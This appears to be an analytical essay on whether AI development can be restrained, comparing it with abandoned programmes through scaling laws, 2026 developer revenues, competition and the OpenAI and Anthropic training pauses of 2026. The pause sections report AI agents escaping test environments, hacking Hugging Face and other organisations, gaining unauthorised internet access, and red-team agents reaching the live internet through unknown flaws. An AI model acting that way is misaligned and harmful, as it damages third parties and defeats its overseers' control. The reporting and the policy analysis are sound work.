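The returns are poor, since halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. But they are regular, so a developer can train several small models, plot the results and estimate how well a much larger one will perform. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Small models had become a cheap early test, like the wind-tunnel models that can make an aircraft programme worth starting.

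Scaling laws reduced only some of the uncertainty. The exact numbers depend on the data and the training method, and later work found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. A model's loss also doesn't directly show what the model will be able to do, how dangerous it will be or what customers will pay for it. Investors were willing to take that risk even before the paper came out. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI had almost nothing to sell.

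OpenAI released ChatGPT for free in November 2022 and began selling a $20 monthly subscription the following February. It had sold software developers access to language models since 2020, but now millions of ordinary people wanted to use one. Subscribers were paying for the general model itself, whereas earlier customers had mostly used AI as a hidden part of something else. A more capable model was now both a better product and a step towards more advanced AI. This does not settle whether the income covers the cost of development in 2026.

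### Did the wrong computers hold neural networks back?

Maas suggests that neural networks may have arrived decades late because of a "hardware lottery". *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced the term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even though it is no better than the alternatives. A good idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure. On this account, the standard processors of the 1970s and 1980s suited programs that followed explicit rules but were badly suited to neural networks, so researchers and sponsors concluded too early that rule-based programs were more promising.

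Good evidence suggests that hardware made a large difference. In 2012 a team led by Google researchers trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. The following year a Stanford-led group trained one of the same size on three machines with graphics chips. This brought an experiment that few laboratories could have afforded within the budgets of many.

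Decades seems too long, though. Suppose computing speed doubled every two years and the right kind of chip would have given researchers a 50-fold advantage from the start. That advantage equals between five and six doublings, or about 11 years of progress. Neural networks also needed examples to learn from, and the 1.2 million labelled photographs used in 2012 came from the internet. Even a perfect neural-network chip in 1975 would have been far too slow, and researchers would have had very little data to train networks on.

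The argument also doesn't show that the losing idea was better. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes this point about the transformer, which has benefited because its calculations suit graphics chips well. That fit may partly explain the transformer's success, but it doesn't prove that some neglected design would have beaten the transformer.

Even a ten-year delay matters for Maas's claim because it ended with the help of chips developed for another market. Engineers made several attempts in the 1980s and 1990s to build fast chips specially for neural networks, but those chips had no market comparable to games. Gamers then paid for generation after generation of better graphics chips, for reasons unrelated to AI. Strategic Computing offers a small earlier example. Carnegie Mellon University put one of its experimental driverless vehicles on the road with an ordinary commercial laptop that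 the programme had not developed.

This made AI researchers' path shorter and cheaper, although it was not interim revenue, because they did not earn the money that gamers spent. Work done elsewhere can turn a programme from a bad investment into a good one, even while nobody is working on the programme itself. If another industry did the first ten years of work on the invented 15-year programme for its own reasons, the chance of success the sponsor needs would fall from 79% to 15%.

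A technology abandoned because of its long development path is therefore less likely to stay abandoned than it seems, at least when the missing parts have other uses. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the initiative's goals were premature. DARPA's decision in the early 1990s could not stop that from changing, because the agency did not control the games industry.

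Maas thinks governments might use hardware lotteries deliberately, by steering investment towards hardware that favours other technologies. This might work, because specialised chips make it expensive to try ideas that don't suit them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could lead researchers to neglect other ways of generating text. But a government would have to know in advance which hardware mattered. In 1993, it would have had to recognise that chips for drawing computer games could one day train neural networks, and persuade the industry to build something else.

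## Does advanced AI have these features now?

Maas judged in August 2022 that the features he listed "appear absent or less strong for AI". Much better evidence became available in late 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November. OpenAI is still private, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from its executives or from unnamed people who have spoken to journalists.

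### A product at every stage

Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, combines many tests into one index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and that the lead has changed 17 times since, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The count runs to mid-2026, when Epoch AI announced the finding in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

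OpenAI keeps releasing models and learns within weeks whether customers want the latest one. The sponsors of the nuclear aircraft waited 15 years for a flight that never happened. OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September 2026. In October it added GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for routine work such as processing invoices, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November, as Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*.

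The path to AI that surpasses people at almost everything may still be long, and nobody knows how much of it is left. But developers can earn revenue before they reach the end, so the length of the path gives them much less reason to stop than it gave the builders of breeder reactors.

Frequent releases also give a developer frequent chances to stop, which makes abandonment more likely in the investment models, but competition makes it less likely. OpenAI's sales surged after GPT-6 and then stalled, largely because customers were less impressed by GPT-6.2, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly blames unpopular models for Anthropic's slower growth in the summer. If one disappointing model can stall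 sales, a developer that released nothing for a year would probably lose many of its customers.

Unlike a half-finished nuclear engine, AI models can also shorten the development that remains, because developers use them in their own research. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports Anthropic's statement in a filing that it may soon reach its internal threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress". The company says that none of its current models has crossed it. If the interim product in the invented 15-year programme halved the time needed and the yearly cost stayed the same, the chance of success the sponsor needs would fall from 79% to 26%, even if nobody bought the product.

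### Revenue and the cost of the next step

AI companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has given run rates of $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. Anthropic says its run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and more than $5 billion by August. At its latest run rate, Anthropic sells about as much in two weeks as DARPA spent on Strategic Computing in ten years, adjusted for inflation.

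| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate | About $50 billion, end of November 2026 (unnamed sources) | About $81 billion, end of October 2026 (company filing) |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion (unnamed source) | $17 billion (company filing) |
| Operating loss, same months | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) | $0.6 billion (company filing) |
| Share of operating costs that revenue covered | 48% (calculated) | 97% (calculated) |
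| Cash and similar assets | More than $130 billion (company statement) | $122 billion before its share sale (company filing) |
| Spending commitments | About $750 billion by the end of the decade (press report) | $900.9 billion, half of it by the end of 2030 (company filing) |

The quarterly figures for OpenAI come from PYMNTS and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which both describe a presentation to investors. The other OpenAI figures come from Hindustan Times. The Anthropic figures come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026), Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) and Tully's analysis *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026).

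OpenAI's run rate is uncertain. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that it was nearing $70 billion, but Friar has since said that it was close to $50 billion at the end of that month. OpenAI's revenue is also hard to compare with Anthropic's. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. This makes Anthropic look larger by comparison.

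Most of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was an accounting charge. Investors held notes convertible into shares, and the estimated value of what the company owed them rose with its valuation. The operating loss is a better guide to whether revenue from customers covers the cost of development.

Anthropic's revenue covered about 35% of its costs in the first half of 2025 and 96% in the first half of 2026, based on the operating figures in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). For a 15-year programme like the invented one, that increase would cut the chance of success the sponsor needs from 52% to 3%. Tully calculates that Anthropic took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of 2026. At that level of spending, it could have carried on without new investors.

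OpenAI was closer to the row of the break-even table in which revenue covers half the cost, where a sponsor needs a 40% chance of success over 15 years, or 8% over five. Revenue had made the programme much easier to justify, but OpenAI still needed about a dollar from elsewhere for every dollar it earned. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report, based on an unnamed source, that the company expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. At that rate, $130 billion would last a little under three years.

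Both companies plan to spend far more than they do now. OpenAI's commitments come to about $188 billion a year if spread evenly over four years, nearly four times its run rate. Anthropic has to pay $70 billion before September 2027, roughly four times its annualized computing spending in the first half of 2026. Its current sales could just about cover that, with little left for staff and other costs. After that, its payments through 2030 average about $117 billion a year, so its sales have to keep growing or it will need outside funding.

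Interim revenue has therefore paid for much of AI development at its present scale, but the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general models) still need investors to fund their planned growth. Investors can refuse, but they mostly want a return, so slowing sales are more likely to put them off than the technology's dangers.

The commitments make stopping harder, because a sponsor saves no money by ending a programme it still has to pay for. Tully reports that 70% of Anthropic's $630 billion of computing contracts, by value, are non-cancellable. If the invented 15-year programme had no revenue but owed 70% of its yearly cost under similar contracts, stopping would save only the other 30%, and a 24% chance of success would justify continuing. The effect on Anthropic is probably smaller, since it could use the computers to serve existing customers or perhaps rent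 them out.

### How uncertain is the payoff?

Existing customers are buying much more AI than they did a year ago. Anthropic reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, which means that for every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spent about $900, even though some had left. The company had 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year in September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Together with the rapid turnover at the top of Epoch AI's index, these figures are good evidence that the models work well enough to sell and are still improving.

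Customers' spending on AI is limited evidence that they profit from it. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, fewer than two in five respondents reported any effect of AI on their company's operating profit. Users can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, so the trial is a poor guide to productivity in late 2026, but it is still a good reason not to treat spending as proof of benefit. Companies may be paying to experiment, and some could stop.

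It is also uncertain whether present methods can reach human-level AI. In a survey the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta later that year to start a company to develop a different kind of system. The survey came before the models of 2026, and developers have changed their methods since, so some respondents may now answer differently.

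The forecasts vary widely. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but a 50% chance only by 2116 that machines could fully automate every occupation. The two questions describe nearly the same event, yet the answers are 69 years apart. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the forecast from the previous year's survey.

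Even the earlier date is too late for an ordinary investor without interim revenue. In the invented example, a programme that cost 1 a year and paid 40 after 21 years would lose money even if success were certain, because the costs with interest would total 64. Its sponsor would need a much larger payoff, a much earlier date or paying customers. AI developers have customers, so they can keep going while experts disagree by decades about when they will reach their goal.

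Investors have also been changing their minds about what AI companies are worth. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some of them cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October. OpenAI lowered its fundraising goal and target valuation that autumn.

The payoff is still uncertain, so on this feature AI looks more like the abandoned programmes than Maas's phrase suggests. But the uncertainty gives developers little reason to hold back. A developer whose lead lasts seven weeks loses a lot by delaying, and technical uncertainty can even encourage spending, as in Roberts and Weitzman's model.

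The investment models also leave out a possible payoff that is bad for everyone. Anthropic warns in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz thinks the filing considerably understates this danger. The warning didn't deter investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share sale on record, and by early December the shares were 45% above the offering price.

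### If the money ran out

A sharp fall in investment would probably slow the most expensive work first. OpenAI would have to cut its spending, renegotiate its computing contracts or find a richer partner. Anthropic could keep operating near its present size for some time, since its customers cover most of its costs. Both companies would still bring in money from their existing models, so they would be more likely to shrink or delay the next training run than to shut those models down.

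Larger companies would not be fully protected. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising income, which should make them more patient than OpenAI. Yet Khaleej Times reports that Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had also sought money from investors. Investors were already nervous. On 4 December, after news that OpenAI's sales had stalled, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, fell 12% in a day. Forlini attributes the fall in AI shares that day partly to turmoil at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips.

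Judged by the questions used earlier for shelved programmes, none of this would be restraint, because development would stop for lack of a sponsor willing to pay for the next step, not because of harm. It would most likely resume when the money came back, as it did after Strategic Computing, and might even cost less. The dot-com collapse of the early 2000s left behind a great deal of fibre-optic cable, which later internet companies could use at low prices. Data centres and trained models would also outlast the companies that paid for them, although chips go out of date much sooner than cable.

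A crash could still make restraint easier for a while. Developers would expect lower sales, so they would give up less revenue by holding back. A government that wanted to limit AI would also face fewer and poorer companies. But someone would have to act before investors became optimistic again.

### One owner or many?

No single institution controls AI development. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI all train large general models, as do several Chinese companies. American AI research depended heavily on DARPA in the late 1980s, but if OpenAI stopped today, its customers could switch to a competitor the same week.

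Openly released models make this harder still, because anyone can download them and nobody can recall the copies. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. If a developer stopped for good, a free model would therefore match its last model in about four months, on average.

Ownership looks more concentrated by country. Epoch AI also finds that every model to lead its index since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government therefore has legal authority over all the companies that have held the lead. If it stopped them, Chinese developers might catch up within a year, or later if their progress depends on learning from American models.

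The supply chain has even fewer owners. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. These suppliers differ from the owners Maas had in mind because they profit from every customer and have little reason of their own to stop. But governments can pressure them. That pressure could become less effective as alternatives improve. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) links to news that the Chinese developer MiniMax has tuned its latest open model for chips from Huawei and Alibaba.

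A few people may be able to stop the work within a single company. Anthropic's co-founders hold 50.1% of the shareholder votes through one special share, so outside investors could not easily overrule them if they decided to give up some revenue for safety. They would still face competitors, however, and Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own.

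### A technology people use and distrust

Public aversion to AI is common and has been growing. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Mint mentions a political backlash against the industry after the American midterm elections in November 2026. Maas's "less strong" therefore describes public aversion to AI better than "absent", though it may also soon be out of date.

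However, people who dislike AI often use it. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million customers pay for ChatGPT and that they make up 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. Italians who voted against nuclear power hardly noticed the cost and still had electricity, but chatbot users would notice at once if a government took their chatbot away.

People who use today's AI products might hardly notice if a company never built the next model. This may explain the strong support in polls for limits on AI that doesn't exist yet. In an October 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for such limits, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. The group has an interest in that result, and people may answer differently when a specific law would make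 them worse off. But if the public sees superintelligence as a separate technology from the AI products people use now, Maas's five features may need to be assessed separately for each.

### Is superintelligence a separate programme?

The best argument against Maas's verdict is that AI is more than one technology. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task, has no customers. It may take a long time to develop, and nobody can be sure that it is possible or what it would be worth. If building it required separate work that added little to the products developers sell, its development path would have all three features, however much ChatGPT earned.

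A sponsor would lose far less by ending a programme if related products could carry on without it. Suppose the invented 15-year programme with an 80% chance of success has a related product that brings in one and a half times the programme's cost. The sponsor gives up 11.5 if ending the programme also ends the product, but only 0.05 if the product can continue. Sunscreen, for example, could continue without molecular assemblers.

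Several people think AI can be separated in this way. Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects the idea that technology follows a single fixed course and defends differential technological development, which means speeding up safer or defensive technologies while slowing dangerous ones. K. Eric Drexler, who first described assemblers, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a collection of specialised AI services could do what people want from a superintelligence without anyone building a single, all-purpose agent. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent figures signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The signatories begin by welcoming innovative AI tools, so they evidently think a ban could leave room for such tools.

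Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. It is very useful to biologists, and improving its predictions doesn't require a system that can also plan, write software or run a company.

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, takes the opposite view. Drago quotes its argument that innovation only "appears as a series of branching choices", such as whether to build agents that take over entire jobs or tools that help workers. On this view, companies that build only tools will lose to companies that build agents. Gwern Branwen argued similarly in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that acts for itself is more useful than one that waits for a person to approve each step, so buyers will keep asking for more autonomy. Both sides have a commercial interest in this dispute. Mechanize benefits if people believe that full automation is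 inevitable, and Drago co-founded an AI company called Workshop Labs.

Mint attributes most of Anthropic's growth to Claude Code, a tool that writes software. AI research consists largely of writing software and running experiments, so a better Claude Code is also a better assistant for building the next Claude. To a large extent, the problem Anthropic has to solve for its customers is also the next one it has to solve to build more advanced AI. This is very different from sunscreen, and it is the strongest evidence that the path to products that sell now is also the path to advanced AI.

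Other products fit the idea of separation better. Neither cheaper data entry, which GPT-6.1 Terra is meant to provide, nor advertising in ChatGPT requires a more intelligent model than existing ones. Friar said that OpenAI's advertising business reached an annual rate of $3 billion on the Monday after Thanksgiving, but she warned against reading too much into a single day. Even that rate would be only about 6% of OpenAI's total run rate. If such products provided most of the income, a developer could afford to stop improving its best model, at least until competitors' models drew its customers away.

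The same general models now seem to lead to both commercial products and superintelligence, so a developer that gave up superintelligence by refusing to train better models would soon damage its own sales. Even if the two came to require separate work, the potential payoff from superintelligence could keep sponsors interested. If the invented programme paid 400 instead of 40, an 8% chance of success would be enough to justify 15 years of work without revenue, and many people at these companies expect superintelligence to be worth far more than anything they sell now.

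The ways developers use their models may be easier to separate than the models themselves. Customers buy help with their own work, not AI that designs its successor with little human involvement, so a developer could give up that use without withdrawing any product. Anthropic says it doesn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely for fully autonomous work of this kind, and it is considering a policy change to keep people in control. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If that reading is right, a developer that held back would lose ground to competitors that went ahead, but would lose much less if they held back too.

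## What do the AI pauses of 2026 show?

If AI lacks the features on Maas's list, its developers should rarely hold back alone, and any halts should be short or cover little of the business. A decision Anthropic made in February 2026 fits this prediction. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling more dangerous models, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge, a change Transformer covered in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It would rarely have such a lead, since the typical stay at the top of Epoch AI's index is about seven weeks.

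The title was premature. Between July and November, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work at least five times.

### What stopped and what carried on

Most of the halts followed discoveries that AI agents had escaped from test environments, broken into other organisations' computers or otherwise exceeded their permissions. The halts affected two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success.

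| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Length and outcome | What stayed on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face | Some internal use of frontier models, and reinforcement learning for the latest models | Two weeks for most training; the largest run started on 28 August | Existing products |
| Anthropic, August | Its models had breached three organisations during tests | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Existing Claude models |
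| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days; work resumed on 1 October | Existing products |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 came out seven weeks later | GPT-6, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra from October |
| Anthropic, November | No specific incident | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining, until January | Existing models, including two released on 9 November |

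OpenAI's pauses were short but had a cost. During the summer pause, the company tested its safeguards in smaller experiments before starting its largest run, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued. In August, OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

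Before ending the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some of them reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. The company announced the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. It is therefore doubtful that 11 days was long enough.

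When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, customers could still buy GPT-6, and they had GPT-6.2 before the end of November. The decision still sounds more serious, because OpenAI gave up a finished product. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic described its summer halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its November delay is the most interesting of the five pauses because no incident forced it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company moved technical staff to safety and security work. It also began setting up computers that would better protect its model weights,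 the numbers a model learns in training, from theft (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

Six weeks is nearly as long as a typical lead, so Amodei had some reason to call the delay "very substantial". Anthropic had already accepted a longer delay. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead.

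Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It still accepts that something in the schedule moved, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also notes that the shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines. The rise makes it hard to argue that investors punished the delay, but it doesn't prove that they welcomed it, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

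### Restraint at a low price

OpenAI's training pauses look like restraint when judged by the four questions used for shelved programmes. The company was willing to pay for the next step, everyone thought the step was feasible, and OpenAI gave harm as its reason at the time. Work also resumed once the company thought it had dealt with the problem. That happened in very few of the historical cases; Congress, for example, did not cancel the Super Collider as a temporary safety measure.

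The companies also had selfish reasons. A developer whose agents hack other firms may face lawsuits and angry regulators, and stolen weights would give a competitor the developer's main asset. So these halts would probably fail AI Impacts' stricter definition, which excludes self-protection. The training pauses were also only delays, whereas Maas's definition refers to withholding a technology indefinitely.

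A handful of halts can't refute Maas's claim, because he wrote only that restraint was "less likely". They do show that profitable development doesn't make restraint impossible, since two companies with paying customers and close rivals stopped valuable work several times within a few months, and Anthropic did so once without an incident to prompt it. But each halt covered only one model, one stage of training or a few weeks, and both companies kept selling AI throughout, which supports his claim.

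Interim revenue may even have made the short pauses easier. OpenAI's customers kept paying for existing models while the company repaired its research systems, whereas a programme with nothing to sell has to ask its sponsor for money to keep an idle team together. But a long pause gives customers time to leave. Suppose that, as rivals release better models, a paused developer loses 1% of its weekly sales in the first week, 2% in the second and so on.

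| Length of pause | Total loss, in weeks of normal sales |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.03 |
| 6 weeks | 0.21 |
| 26 weeks | 3.5 |
| 52 weeks | 13.8 |

The half-year pause is 13 times as long as the two-week pause but costs 117 times as much, even if every customer returns the day it ends. A developer's willingness to stop for two weeks is therefore poor evidence that it would stop for a year. A two-week pause does show that managers can halt training quickly when they want to, and that a company can survive the halt.

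### Why developers want to slow down together

In July, employees of frontier developers published an open letter about pacing AI development. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats the letter as a starting point for the debate. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. Amodei feared that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom", and he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. ANI reported at the time that Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. A company that slows down while its rivals don't loses far more ground than one that admits evaluators.

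Under a voluntary rule described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, which is four to six times as long as Anthropic is willing to wait on its own. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen them, so the gap could narrow.

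No customer pays for this use of the models, yet Anthropic chose only two weeks, which suggests that it worries about falling behind in research as much as about losing sales. Some people who build AI apparently feel trapped by this. The writer Ruxandra Teslo told a reporter that some want an outside force to stop them but "feel they can't stop on their own" (Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*). Her remark is second-hand, but it fits what the companies have done.

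A company also gives up little by calling for joint action. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic promised in June to slow down only if every rival did the same, a promise it might never have to keep. The November delay is better evidence of sincerity because it did not depend on anyone else.

People oppose a slowdown for several reasons:

- Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who would be able to switch it off. He also expects large developers to write rules that only companies with many lawyers can follow (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).
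- A slower company may simply be overtaken. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei himself puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months.
- Delay postpones the benefits. Amodei gives this as one reason for rejecting a complete pause, along with the danger that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first and his belief that companies can build it safely.
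- Some developers think they need advanced models to prepare for other people's. While OpenAI's largest run was still on hold, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar development elsewhere (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

Le Pogam's objection would apply to almost any regulation, but that doesn't make it wrong. But denying regulators the benefit of the doubt would mean giving it to companies that have just let their agents break into other people's computers.

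Others think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would probably need an agreement. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Because the unilateral pause is meant to help start negotiations, it need not last long enough to solve the safety problem by itself.

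### Dropping a product and dropping a technology

Organisations abandon AI systems quite often, usually with less publicity than OpenAI. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports to find out why. They sorted the reasons into six groups, then looked for these reasons in two sets of real cases.

The first set came from a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI, which had 2,109 entries by October 2025. Chappidi and Singh searched the developers' responses for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal", and found 91 cases in which someone had actually abandoned an AI system. The second set came from a survey of people who build or manage AI systems. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 abandoned projects, and another five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. The table leaves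 out those five. A single system may have been abandoned for several reasons.

| Reason for abandonment | 91 public cases | 12 survey cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as discrimination or privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Complaints, protests or other feedback | 45 to 48 | 6 |
| Legal concerns | 37 to 38 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 23 to 26 | 11 |
| Organisational problems, such as changed priorities | 3 to 10 | 8 |
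| Lack of money, computing power or expertise | 4 | 6 |

Some figures are ranges because the paper's text and its summary of the results give different counts. Much of the large contrast between the columns comes from how the researchers found the cases. A database of controversies will contain many ethical complaints, and 85% of its abandoned systems were already in use. Most of the survey cases ended before the public could complain. The survey's twelve cases, all from volunteers, are also too few to give reliable percentages. Still, nobody in the survey gave ethical concerns as the only reason for abandoning a project, and nearly everyone mentioned trouble getting the system to work.

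That resembles the history of nuclear aircraft and Strategic Computing, where poor performance mattered more than fear. The official reason can be misleading here too. Critics of Stanford University's language model Alpaca worried about misinformation, but Chappidi and Singh report that the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

These cases provide little evidence about whether anyone could give up AI as a whole. One organisation in the survey stopped building its own large language model, partly because buying one was easier and cheaper. Two others also found that outsourcing made more sense. An organisation that abandons its own system for this reason may become a customer of a frontier developer, which could support further AI development.

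Chappidi and Singh also excluded many cases because the system had come back. Uber stopped testing its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. The recruitment company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening software and kept the rest. OpenAI similarly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and then released GPT-6.2. A developer with many versions of a product can drop a troublesome one and still pursue the same goal.

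### A speed limit

Most of the historical programmes ended when their payoff looked poor. Developers of advanced AI, by contrast, can see the financial payoff, but the harm remains uncertain. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this situation with a firm that can learn about a technology by expanding it or by waiting. Expansion reveals how the technology behaves at a larger scale but is irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits.

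The technology is either good or bad for society. If *v* is society's payoff at a given scale, the firm's payoff is

*u* = *g*(*v*)

where *g* is an increasing, convex function with *g*(0) = 0. So the firm gains when society gains and loses when society loses, but it gives harm too little weight compared with benefit. It may also know more than the regulator.

Suppose a technology will last two years and cannot be withdrawn once it is in use. Its yearly effect on society is a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a harm of 30 if it is dangerous. There is an 80% chance that it is safe, and waiting a year would reveal whether it is. The firm bears only a tenth of the harm.

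| | Start now | Wait a year, then start only if safe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff to society | 4 | 8 |
| Expected payoff to the firm | 14.8 | 8 |

The firm would start sooner than society would like. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the scale she would choose herself, given the evidence she has. She raises the cap when the evidence improves, and the firm may always stay below it. In the example, the cap would be zero for the first year and would rise in the second only if the technology proved safe.

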